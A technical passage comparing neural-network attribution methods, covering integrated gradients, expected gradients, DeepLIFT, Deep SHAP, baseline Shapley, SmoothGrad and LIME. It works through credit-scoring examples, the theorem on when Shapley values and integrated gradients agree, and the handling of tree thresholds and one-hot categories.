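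Some models need only a few steps. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), the total for a small image model was within 1 percent of the right value at eight steps. A default of 50 may therefore be more than one model needs and far too low for another.

### Averaging over baselines

IG with a single baseline assigns an attribution of 0 to any feature that already has its baseline value. If the baseline has no missed payments, an applicant who has never missed one gets an attribution of 0 for that feature, even if it is the main reason for their low risk score. Likewise, black pixels in an image get an attribution of 0 when the baseline is black.

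Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) address this in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* with expected gradients, which average IG over baselines from the data:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ ], at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x′ is a random background row and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The four past applicants from the previous section average two missed payments, so under the lender's score f = 2a + 10b, a clean record now gets an attribution of 2 × (0 − 2) = −4.

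The attributions from the full average add up to exactly f(x) minus the average score of the background rows. A finite sample of rows and positions gives an approximation of this total.

Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalized networks for undesirable attributions. One random draw per example was enough because the errors average out over many training steps, but a single explanation needs far more draws. On 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat IG on 17, mostly by a few percent or less. On the first score, which tests how well a method finds the features that push the output up, expected gradients reached 3.73, IG 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and random attributions 0.03. Measuring contribution instead of slope made far more difference on that score than the choice of baseline.

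### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT gets a complete attribution from two runs of the network and one backward pass. The first run uses the baseline and records each unit's output as its reference value. The second uses the input being explained. The backward pass starts with the difference between the two runs' scores and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the features.

DeepLIFT calculates attributions using multipliers. A multiplier is the contribution of a unit's change to some later change, divided by the unit's own change, like a derivative for a finite difference. Shrikumar and colleagues combine multipliers as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying along each path through the network and summing over the paths. A feature's attribution is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times its multiplier for the score.

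For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a nonlinearity with one input z and one output y, the Rescale rule sets

m = (y − y′)/(z − z′)

where y′ and z′ are the reference values. If z and z′ are almost equal, the program uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. In the saturation example, the ReLU's input 1 − x goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, the feature's multiplier is ½, and its attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, the same as IG's.

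The table applies all the methods to the lender's two flagging rules. The stricter rule requires both marks, which a network can compute as max(0, a + b − 1). The applicant has both marks and the baseline has neither. Expected gradients uses that baseline as its only background row.

| Method | Where it evaluates the model | Either mark is enough | Both marks are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | x | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
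| Gradient × input | x | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | noisy copies of x | about (0, 0) | about (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | x, and x with one feature replaced | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | the line from x′ to x | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Expected gradients | random points on lines from background rows to x | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | x and x′ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Baseline Shapley | every mixture of x and x′ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

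The gap is 1 in both columns, and the attributions from each of the last four methods sum to exactly that. Among the perturbation methods, occlusion matches saliency and baseline Shapley matches IG. For these rules, how far a method moves from the explained input matters more than which family it belongs to.

Rescale and IG usually give similar results because both average slopes. IG averages the slope of the whole network along the line, while Rescale averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages. The results can still differ, because a product of averages generally differs from the average of the products. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods correlate very highly on networks without multiplications between units, especially simple ones. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Rescale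 as a layer-wise version of IG that stays close to it when there are few layers.

Shrikumar and colleagues also offer a second rule, RevealCancel, for cases where positive and negative changes cancel inside a unit. Take min(a, b), which a network can compute as a − max(0, a − b), at (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Rescale and IG attribute the whole output to the smaller input, giving (0, 1). RevealCancel splits the change entering the ReLU into its positive and negative parts and averages each part's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. This gives (½, ½), the same as the baseline Shapley value. So the choice of rule can determine whether DeepLIFT agrees with gradient-based or perturbation-based methods.

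The DeepLIFT paper tested the Rescale and RevealCancel rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. A network had to recognize two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, and one of its tasks was to detect sequences containing both. Gradient × input, IG and Rescale occasionally missed the TAL1 pattern on that task. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer made the attributions noisier. DeepLIFT's completeness property doesn't determine which layers should use which rule.

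### Why products have no single rule

A weighted sum separates neatly into contributions, but a product does not. If a unit computes uv, and its inputs change from u′ and v′ by Δu and Δv, the product changes by

v′Δu + u′Δv + ΔuΔv

The first term belongs to u and the second to v. The third exists only because both inputs changed. Completeness holds whether the third term is given to u, given to v or split equally between them.

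The Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with a single input, not products of two variables. Using the ordinary derivative for a product breaks completeness, as Ancona and colleagues show with the function max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂). At (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the score rises from 0 to 1. Rescale gives the first ReLU a multiplier of ½ and the second a multiplier of 1, and the ordinary derivative of the product is 1 for each factor. Multiplying by the input changes of 2 and 1 gives attributions of (1, 1), which sum to twice the change in score. IG gives (¾, ¼) and baseline Shapley gives (½, ½), both of which sum to 1.

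Plain feed-forward networks for tabular data rarely multiply units together, but the gates of recurrent networks and the attention layers of Transformers do so routinely.

Deep SHAP splits the joint term equally. Lundberg and Lee compute Shapley values for each small component of the network, convert them into multipliers and pass those backward as DeepLIFT does. Their original version uses the average input as its baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses a sample of baselines instead, and extends the method to pipelines in which, for example, a tree model feeds a neural network. Chen and colleagues classify the result as a biased estimate of marginal Shapley values. A larger sample of baselines reduces the sampling error but not this bias, which comes from working layer by layer.

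### Equal functions, unequal attributions

Two networks can compute the same output for every input and still have different internal structures. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give both the same attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. IG has this property because derivatives depend only on the function a network computes, but DeepLIFT lacks it.

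Their counterexample uses two small networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. This changes the input to the outer ReLU only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. At (3, 1) both output 1. In f, the first ReLU passes on the full change of 3 and the outer one has a multiplier of ½, so DeepLIFT gives x₁ an attribution of 1.5. In g, the first ReLU passes on a change of only 2 and the outer one has a multiplier of 1, so x₁ gets 2.

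Sundararajan and Najmi give an even simpler example for Deep SHAP, the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. If the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to x₃ and half to the intermediate product, and then divides the product's half equally between x₁ and x₂. If the network computes x₂x₃ first, x₁ gets half the credit and x₂ and x₃ get a quarter each.

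| Method | Network f | Network g | (x₁x₂)x₃ | x₁(x₂x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | (¼, ¼, ½) | (½, ¼, ¼) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Baseline Shapley | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |

The first two columns use DeepLIFT with Rescale, and the last two use Deep SHAP. The three features in the product are interchangeable and have equal values, so symmetry requires them to receive equal attributions. The layer-by-layer method also breaks this requirement, even though the Shapley value used at each step satisfies it.

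Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for finite differences. Finite differences multiply correctly along a chain of steps with one input each, because the intermediate changes cancel. The problem arises when several features feed into one unit, because the Rescale multiplier describes the unit's response to all of them changing together, but the program applies it to each one separately.

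IG and Shapley values with a fixed value function therefore depend only on the input-output function, while DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP also depend on how the network computes it. This distinction does not match the division into perturbation and gradient methods either. Path-dependent TreeSHAP also depends on the model's internal structure, since it gave different attributions for two equivalent trees.

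A researcher studying a network's internal computation might accept this dependence, but it is harder to defend in a lender's letter to a rejected applicant. Retraining could produce the same function with different weights, which would change the stated reasons without changing any decision. The dependence also complicates comparisons between methods. It may explain part of the gap that Xie and Al-Moubayed found between IG and DeepExplainer on a neural network, in addition to the difference in baselines.

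The wiring matters more in some networks than in others. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was a good and faster substitute for IG on the simple networks without products that they tested. The substitution is riskier on other networks. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on patient records. DeepLIFT did worse than random attributions in three of the nine combinations of model and task, and all three involved attention.

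## The exact condition under which Shapley values and integrated gradients agree

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley gave the same attributions for the lender's linear score and for both flagging rules, but different ones for the lender's probability and for min(a, b). Each comparison used exact values and the same single baseline for both methods, so sampling error and mismatched settings can't explain the pattern. The two methods take different routes from the baseline to the input, and whether that difference changes the attributions depends on the model.

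### Two routes through one box

With d features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a d-dimensional box, which is a rectangle when d = 2. A path method follows a path from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the part of the score's change that comes from the change in that feature. IG uses the diagonal, along which all the features change together at constant rates.

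Baseline Shapley is also a path method. Switching features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones follows a path along the edges of the box. Only one feature changes on each edge, so that feature gets the whole change in the score and no gradient is needed. Two features allow two paths, depending on whether a or b changes first. With d features there are d! paths, and *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) describes the Shapley value as the average over all of them.

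*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) points out that baseline Shapley therefore uses the model's output only at the corners of the box. IG uses only the slopes along the diagonal. The functions ab and a²b are equal at all four corners of the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so baseline Shapley gives (½, ½) for both. IG gives (½, ½) for ab but (⅔, ⅓) for a²b, because the slope of a²b in a is twice its slope in b along the diagonal.

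Both methods come from the economics of cost sharing, where IG is known as the Aumann-Shapley method and baseline Shapley as a form of the Shapley-Shubik method. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, and later Sundararajan and Najmi, explain how to get IG from baseline Shapley. They cut each feature's change into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player, so a random order of the players is a walk through a fine grid. When m is large, few walks stray far from the diagonal, because most of a's steps are unlikely to come before most of b's. If the score is smooth, the Shapley values of the steps, added up for each feature, approach the IG attributions.

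The table shows this for two functions at a = 5 and b = 1, with a baseline of zeros.

| Steps per feature | (a + b)³ | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley) | (170, 46) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 2 | (175, 41) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 5 | (178, 38) | (0.17, 0.83) |
| Limit (IG) | (180, 36) | (0, 1) |

For the cube, a adds 125 if it changes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it changes last, so its Shapley value is the average, 170. Along the diagonal, both slopes equal 108α² at a fraction α of the way, and their average is 36. Multiplying this by the changes of 5 in a and 1 in b gives integrated gradients attributions of 180 and 36.

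For the minimum, b is the smaller value all along the diagonal, so IG gives it all the credit. Baseline Shapley follows the edges, changing one feature at a time. Since min(5, 0) and min(0, 1) are both 0, whichever feature changes last gets the full 1, and each feature averages ½. Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 as the baseline Shapley values for this example, but those numbers do not follow from their definition. Neither value can be negative, because raising either feature never lowers the minimum.

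### The theorem

Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for smooth functions, the two methods agree for every choice of baseline and input if and only if the function has the form

f(x) = Σ c_S · Πxᵢ + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)

The first sum runs over sets S of features, each with its own constant c_S, and the product multiplies the features in S. This is the multilinear part, in which no feature is multiplied by itself. The second sum adds any smooth function of each single feature. So 3ab − 2abc + a⁴ has this form, but a²b, (a + b)³ and e^(a+b) do not. Ward and colleagues prove agreement for products of two features. Sun and Sundararajan prove it for products of any number of features, and also prove that functions of this form are the only ones for which the two methods agree.

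The single-feature functions are the easy part, since every path gives feature i the whole change in gᵢ.

To see why the multilinear part works, suppose that each feature switches to its actual value at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders are then equally likely, so the average change in output when a feature switches is its Shapley value. When feature i switches at time α, each other feature has already switched with probability α, whereas IG at position α moves each other feature a fraction α of the way. If the function is linear in each feature separately, moving a feature 30 percent of the way has the same average effect as switching it fully with a probability of 30 percent. The average slope in feature i is therefore the same in both cases, and averaging over α gives the same attribution. In 1972, the game theorist Guillermo Owen showed how to obtain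 the Shapley values of any game by applying the Aumann-Shapley method to a multilinear function.

Sun and Sundararajan had in mind formulas that people write down, such as a company's spending on an imported good, which is the amount bought times the unit price times the exchange rate. In their example, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each factor's change by its slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Baseline Shapley and IG both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86. The two methods agree even though the factors interact strongly, so agreement does not mean that the features act separately.

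Sun and Sundararajan prove that only one attribution method satisfies their axioms for functions of this form, and both baseline Shapley and IG reduce to it, so an analyst does not have to choose between them. The axioms require that the attributions for a sum of functions equal the sum of each function's attributions, that an unused feature get zero attribution, and that attributions stay the same when features are relabeled or their units or zero points change. They also require that, if raising a feature never lowers the score, a feature that has risen not get a negative attribution.

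The baseline still matters, but it affects both methods equally. For f = ab at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey find that moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the IG attributions from (½, ½) to (0, 1). By the theorem, the baseline Shapley values change in the same way.

Because the two methods agree for every baseline on this class of functions, marginal Shapley values equal expected gradients when both use the same background rows. If IG instead uses the mean of those rows as its only baseline, it can disagree with marginal Shapley values even on a model that meets the condition exactly. For example, take f = ab at (1, 1) with the background rows (0, 0) and (2, 2). Marginal Shapley values and expected gradients both give (−½, −½), but IG from the mean row gives (0, 0) because the mean row is the input itself.

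### The proof for two features

The argument uses the mixed second derivative f_ab, which measures how fast the slope in b changes as a rises. The diagonal cuts the rectangle into triangle T₁, which contains the corner where only a has changed, and triangle T₂, which contains the corner where only b has changed.

On the walk that moves a first, a already has its final value when b starts to move. At each value of b, this walk uses b's slope at the edge of the rectangle, while IG uses it at the diagonal. The two slopes differ by the total of f_ab between the diagonal and the edge. Adding up these differences over all values of b gives the integral of f_ab over T₁, so b's credit on this walk exceeds its IG attribution by that amount. On the walk that moves b first, b's credit falls short of its IG attribution by the integral over T₂. Baseline Shapley averages the two walks, so

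Shapley_b − IG_b = ½ (∫ f_ab over T₁ − ∫ f_ab over T₂)

The gap for a is the same size with the opposite sign, because both methods divide the same total.

For (a + b)³ at (5, 1), f_ab is 6(a + b). Its average is 22 over T₁ and 14 over T₂, and each triangle has an area of 2.5, so the integrals are 55 and 35. Half their difference is 10, which equals the gap between b's Shapley value of 46 and its integrated gradients attribution of 36.

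The function min(a, b) is not smooth, but the formula still works if the integral includes the jump in slope. The slope in b jumps from 0 to 1 as a rises past b, and f_ab is zero away from the line a = b. That line lies entirely in T₂, where the jumps add up to 1, so the gap is −½. Baseline Shapley assigns ½ to b, while IG assigns it 1.

If f_ab is constant, its integrals over the two triangles are equal because the triangles have equal areas, so the methods agree. Sun and Sundararajan prove the converse by applying the equality to a rectangle and to its lower-left and upper-right quarters. Subtracting these two quarters from the whole leaves the other two, so the integral of f_ab over the upper-left quarter must equal its integral over the lower-right one. Repeating this with shifted rectangles of any size shows that f_ab has the same value at any two points where one lies below and to the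 right of the other. Any two points have a third that lies below and to the right of both, so f_ab must be constant. The function is then a multiple of ab plus a function of a alone and a function of b alone.

With more features, the same argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed. The mixed derivative with respect to a pair may depend on the other features but not on the pair itself. The functions that meet this condition for every pair are exactly those in the theorem.

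The two methods therefore differ when the strength of the interaction varies within the box and the variation does not balance across the diagonal. A strong interaction alone does not make them differ. Training does not force a neural network to satisfy the condition for agreement, and IG in its usual form cannot be applied to step functions such as decision trees.

### Agreement at one input can be an accident

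The theorem requires agreement for every pair of endpoints. For a single pair, f_ab can have the same integral over both triangles even when it is far from constant, as happened with the lender's flagging rules. The rule that requires either mark equals min(1, a + b) on the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its only bend is along the line a + b = 1, and half of that line lies in each triangle. The methods agreed because the two marks were interchangeable and had equal values.

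Hama and colleagues describe a wider set of such cases. Every feature is first rescaled so that its baseline value is 0 and its actual value is 1. If each interaction is then a product of the same function applied to each of its features, baseline Shapley and IG agree for that pair of endpoints. One example is e^(a+b), the product of eᵃ and eᵇ. With a baseline of zeros, both methods give about 3.19 to each feature at (1, 1). At (2, 1), IG gives (12.7, 6.4) and baseline Shapley gives (11.9, 7.2). The researchers note that all the interactions their result covers are quite special because they stay the same when their rescaled features swap places.

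*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) provides a way to see where a disagreement comes from. It expands the score in powers of the features' changes from the baseline and shows that IG divides each term among its features in proportion to their exponents. Baseline Shapley divides each term equally, because a term stays at zero until all its features have changed. The cube at (5, 1) has four terms:

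| Term | Value | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| a³ | 125 | (125, 0) | (125, 0) |
| 3a²b | 75 | (50, 25) | (37.5, 37.5) |
| 3ab² | 15 | (5, 10) | (7.5, 7.5) |
| b³ | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Total | 216 | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |

All of the disagreement comes from the two middle terms, and part of it cancels. With a baseline of zeros, the two methods agree for every input on a term with equal exponents, such as a²b², even though it isn't multilinear. But for the same term with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 2), IG gives (2.83, 1.17) and baseline Shapley gives (2.5, 1.5). The methods may therefore agree across a whole dataset with one baseline and disagree with another.

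Hama and colleagues also use the theorem to speed up their cohort Shapley method, which defines v(S) as the average prediction for observed rows that resemble the explained input on the features in S. Computing its exact values takes time exponential in the number of features, so they replace the yes-or-no choice of rows with weights that change gradually, and apply IG to the weighted average. The theorem doesn't apply exactly because this average is a ratio of two multilinear functions, which isn't itself multilinear. They prove that, with many features, the ratio is nearly multilinear over almost all of the box. However, IG's diagonal starts at a corner where this approximation fails, so their experiments are better evidence that the method works than the proof is. On particle-collision data with 16 features, the IG version ranked features almost as well as exact cohort Shapley.

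### The axioms that separate them

Shapley values and integrated gradients (IG) both satisfy completeness, linearity and symmetry, and both assign zero to unused features, so these properties do not distinguish the two methods. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that this was already acknowledged in the original case for IG, where the only objection to the Shapley version was the amount of computation it requires. Later papers found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) replaces those claims with four sets of axioms that do identify it uniquely.

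Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness results differ in one axiom, which is demand monotonicity for baseline Shapley and proportionality for integrated gradients.

Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. If the score is a penalty of (a + b)³ on total debt across two loans, with a = 5 and b = 1, IG attributes 180 to the larger loan and 36 to the smaller, five times as much. Baseline Shapley attributes only 3.7 times as much to the larger loan.

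IG can violate demand monotonicity, the rule that raising a feature must not lower its attribution if raising it never lowers the score. For the function min(a, b) with b = 1 and a baseline of zeros, IG attributes 0.9 to a when a = 0.9. If a rises to 1.1, the score rises to 1, but a's attribution falls to 0 because b is now the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The baseline Shapley value of a rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

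Analysts often take the logarithm of a column in a table. Ward and colleagues point out that a nonlinear change of scale like this doesn't change baseline Shapley values but can change IG, because IG's straight path on the new scale is a curve on the old one. Suppose a model computes ab, with a = 5 and b = 1. Both methods give (2.5, 2.5) from a baseline of zeros. If the table instead stores u = a², and the model takes the square root before multiplying, the predictions and baseline Shapley values stay the same, but IG gives (1.67, 3.33).

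These results don't make either method right for every model. Sundararajan and Najmi find IG's answer for the cube somewhat more principled, but proportionality means little for columns that nobody would add together, such as age and income. Ward and colleagues suggest choosing the method whose path makes sense for the problem. All-or-nothing switches suit a game between players, because a team cannot field half a player, whereas a continuous feature can sensibly take intermediate values. By that standard, baseline Shapley suits a yes-or-no feature such as a past bankruptcy, and IG suits a continuous one such as the fraction of a credit limit in use. Many tables, however, contain both kinds of column.

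### SmoothGrad and a version of LIME

A different pair of methods from the two families agrees under much weaker conditions on the model. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, a simplified LIME that fits a straight-line model to the scores of such copies. They prove that both methods approach the same attributions as the number of copies grows:

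φ = Σ⁻¹ · cov(z, f(z))

Here z is a noisy copy drawn from a Gaussian distribution centered on x, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(z, f(z)) lists the covariance of each feature with the score.

With one feature, the formula is the covariance of z and f(z) divided by the variance of z. This is the usual slope of a regression line, which is C-LIME's attribution. For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, by which the covariance of z and f(z) under Gaussian noise equals the variance of z times the average slope of f. Dividing by the variance leaves the average slope, which is SmoothGrad's attribution.

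The result requires both methods to use the same Gaussian noise, so the features have to be continuous. It also depends on C-LIME giving every copy equal weight, having no penalty that drops weak features, and skipping the step in which standard LIME sorts numerical values into bins. The score also has to be continuous, because a step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere while a regression can still find a trend.

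Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks trained on one simulated table and two real ones about company bankruptcies and online shopping. They dropped the categorical columns and rescaled the rest to a common spread so that one noise level suited them all. The two explanations were nearly the same with only about 100 noisy copies of the input, far fewer than the theoretical bounds require. The match also extends partly to a version of C-LIME that penalizes the squared coefficients. If the noise is independent and has the same variance in every feature, the penalty shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor, so their ranking does not change.

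SmoothGrad and C-LIME both measure sensitivity near x, not contribution relative to a baseline, so this result does not reconcile SHAP with IG. For (a + b)³ at (5, 1), with noise of variance 1 in each feature, both approach (114, 114), close to the plain slopes of (108, 108). IG gives (180, 36) and baseline Shapley gives (170, 46), which are much closer to each other than to the SmoothGrad and C-LIME values.

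Agarwal and colleagues leave the connection between SHAP and IG to future work, although a theorem by Sun and Sundararajan had settled it for baseline Shapley ten years earlier. The theorem does not extend to conditional Shapley values, which can differ from IG even on a linear model.

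## Thresholds, trees and categories in tabular models

The theorem on when Shapley values and integrated gradients agree assumes a smooth score, but many models of tabular data are not smooth. Decision trees split applicants at thresholds, and a neural network trained on the same table can learn steps nearly as sharp. Tables also mix dollars, years and percentages with categories such as type of housing, which have no numerical scale. Gradient methods depend on small changes along a meaningful scale, and in many tables only a few columns have one.

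### Zero slopes in tree models

Suppose a lender flags applicants whose share of missed past payments, a, is above 0.3 and whose share of credit limit in use, b, is above 0.7. A decision tree can express this rule with one split at a = 0.3 and another at b = 0.7, giving an output of 1 for flagged applicants and 0 for everyone else. The output is constant between splits, so its slope there is zero, and it jumps at a split, so its slope there is undefined. An ensemble adds up many trees, which makes the jumps smaller and more numerous, but its output is still flat between them.

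Saliency is therefore zero for almost every applicant. IG also gives (0, 0) for an applicant at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although the model's outputs at those two points differ by 1. The straight line between them crosses each split at a single point, which adds nothing to the integral. IG's completeness rests on the fundamental theorem for line integrals, which *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends to continuous models made of differentiable pieces. The extension covers ReLU networks but not trees.

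Estimating the slopes numerically doesn't help. If a program raises *a* by 0.01 and divides the change in output by 0.01, it gets 0 for most applicants and 100 for someone just below the first threshold who is already above the second. Sundararajan and Najmi say that IG does not apply to tree ensembles, and Krishna and colleagues left gradient methods out of their tests on trees.

### Which threshold gets the credit

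A smooth approximation of the same rule has usable gradients:

f(a, b) = s(100(a − 0.3)) · s(100(b − 0.7)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each factor rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few hundredths of its threshold. If the lender flags applicants above either threshold, the version is 1 minus the product of (1 − s) for the two features. The table gives approximate attributions for the applicant at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

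| Method | Both thresholds necessary | Either threshold enough |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | (0.004, 0.65) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Baseline Shapley | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

Saliency is zero for both features because the applicant is far enough above both thresholds that the score is flat. SmoothGrad gives b a nonzero attribution because the noise often moves b below 0.7, but it gives a almost none because the noise almost never moves a below 0.3.

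IG follows the diagonal, where a and b rise together. At 0.3, a passes its threshold, but b is still too low, so the score stays near 0. At 0.7, b passes its threshold and the score jumps to 1, so b gets all the credit. When passing either threshold is enough, the score jumps at 0.3 and a gets all the credit. Baseline Shapley uses only the scores at the four corners of the square, so its attributions don't depend on where the thresholds lie between 0 and 1.

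The formula from the previous section gives the same gap. The mixed derivative is concentrated around (0.3, 0.7), on one side of the diagonal. Its integral is 1 over the triangle on that side and 0 over the other, so b's Shapley value is ½ lower than its IG attribution.

IG's attributions can change abruptly. Suppose the applicant has missed 45 percent of payments instead of all of them, with b still at 1. On the line from the baseline, a passes its threshold two-thirds of the way along and b passes its own later, at 70 percent, so b keeps the credit. If the applicant has missed 40 percent, a passes its threshold three-quarters of the way along, after b, and all the credit moves to a, although the prediction is almost exactly 1 in both cases.

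A change of scale can do the same. Suppose 80 percent of past applicants have missed less than 30 percent of their payments, and an analyst replaces a with its percentile rank. The threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.8, so IG now credits a instead of b. A tree can make the same predictions from either version because it uses only the order of the values. Baseline Shapley is also unaffected by a change of scale in any single feature. For models built on thresholds, this makes IG's attribution to one feature over the other hard to defend unless the scale itself is meaningful.

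Averaging over background data reduces the disagreement in one of the two cases. Suppose past applicants are spread evenly over the square, with a and b independent. For the rule that needs both thresholds, the attributions to (a, b) are about (0.11, 0.68) under expected gradients and (0.195, 0.595) under marginal Shapley. Both methods rank b first because many more applicants fall below b's threshold than below a's, and comparisons with those who fall below b's alone give b all the credit. For the rule that needs only one threshold, past applicants contribute to the attributions only if they fall below both. Expected gradients gives (0.19, 0.02), while marginal Shapley gives (0.105, 0.105).

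### Extending integrated gradients to trees

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) adapts IG to models with jumps. The method follows the same straight line, applies ordinary IG to the smooth stretches and handles each jump separately. To justify its treatment of jumps, the paper replaces a jump with steeper and steeper smooth ramps. If the split involves only one feature and each ramp varies only with that feature, that feature gets the whole change in the score. On the lender's tree, the method gives (0, 1) when both thresholds are necessary and (1, 0) when either is enough, as IG does on the smooth approximations.

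If the line crosses two or more splits at the same point, there is no order in which to credit them, so the method computes Shapley values from the scores in the regions around that point. With both thresholds at 0.5, the tree's attributions are (½, ½).

Such crossings are routine for yes-or-no columns. A tree usually splits a column of zeros and ones at 0.5, so all the columns that change between baseline and input reach their splits halfway along the line. Ward and colleagues point out that the generalized gradient method then recovers ordinary Shapley values. On a table of yes-or-no columns, it is therefore effectively a perturbation method. The number of surrounding regions doubles with each extra column, so they suggest sampling, as perturbation methods do.

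Merrill and colleagues worked on loan underwriting, where a lender might combine boosted trees with a neural network, then convert the result into a rank so that it can approve a fixed share of applicants. Plain IG can't handle the trees. TreeSHAP can explain the trees' raw output, but converting its attributions to the rank scale requires assuming that the inputs are independent. Generalized IG and Shapley values computed by perturbation can both explain the whole pipeline.

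The paper also proves that its method is the only one that satisfies a particular set of axioms. One axiom says that attributions may not depend on the model's behavior away from the path. This excludes baseline Shapley, which uses corners that are not on the straight path, so the theorem helps little in choosing between the two methods.

### Points between categories

Analysts have to encode categories, such as renting and owning a home, as numbers before a model can use them. One-hot encoding creates one column per category and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. With columns r for renting and o for owning, a renter is (1, 0) and an owner is (0, 1). IG's path from one to the other passes through (½, ½), an encoding that no real person has.

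If integer codes represent renting as 0, owning as 1 and living rent-free as 2, the midpoint between renting and living rent-free is owning. An embedding replaces each category with a learned vector, and the average of two such vectors need not correspond to any category. With all three encodings, IG depends on how the model responds to inputs that the training data may not cover.

Perturbation methods can also create impossible rows. If they switch r and o separately, they produce rows for people who both rent and own, or who do neither. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes the same problem in LIME, which can generate rows with two occupations or none.

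These rows can make the explanations of two models differ even when the models give every real applicant the same score. Let b again be the share of the credit limit in use, and compare f = ob with g = o(1 − r)b. An owner always has r = 0, so f and g are equal for every real applicant. The baseline is a renter with b = 0, and the input is an owner with b = 1. In the table, the housing attribution is the sum of the attributions for r and o.

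| Method, attributions as (housing, credit use) | f = ob | g = o(1 − r)b |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, columns summed | (½, ½) | (⅔, ⅓) |
| Baseline Shapley, columns switched separately and summed | (½, ½) | (⅔, ⅓) |
| Baseline Shapley, housing switched as one feature | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

In g, the score stays at 0 until all three columns have changed, so each column gets a third of the attribution and housing's two columns get two thirds. Switching the whole variable at once avoids impossible housing values and gives the same answer for both models. Perturbation methods can easily do this, but IG can't, because its path still passes through the mixtures even if the program sums the columns' attributions afterwards.

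In Patel's setup, the model's own pipeline performs the one-hot encoding, so the explanation methods work with 12 variables instead of 106 columns and replace one whole occupation with another. Otherwise, occupation alone would have received 15 attributions. The background consists of 40 real people, because averaging integer codes could produce a fractional code, which the encoder would represent as a person with no occupation.

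### Adding up the columns of one variable

When separate columns are unavoidable, the usual remedy is to sum their signed attributions. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a non-smoker whose low risk of lung cancer could be credited both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0. Both columns encode the same fact, so the split between them can be arbitrary.

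A linear model shows why the signed sum works. Suppose its housing weights are 3 for renting and 1 for owning. Lowering both weights by 1, to 2 and 0, and raising the constant term by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. When an owner is compared with a renter, the attributions for the owning and renting columns are 1 and −3 in the first model, and 0 and −2 in the second. The individual attributions differ, but both pairs sum to −2, which is the difference in score between an owner and a renter. Adding absolute values would give 4 for the first model and 2 for the second.

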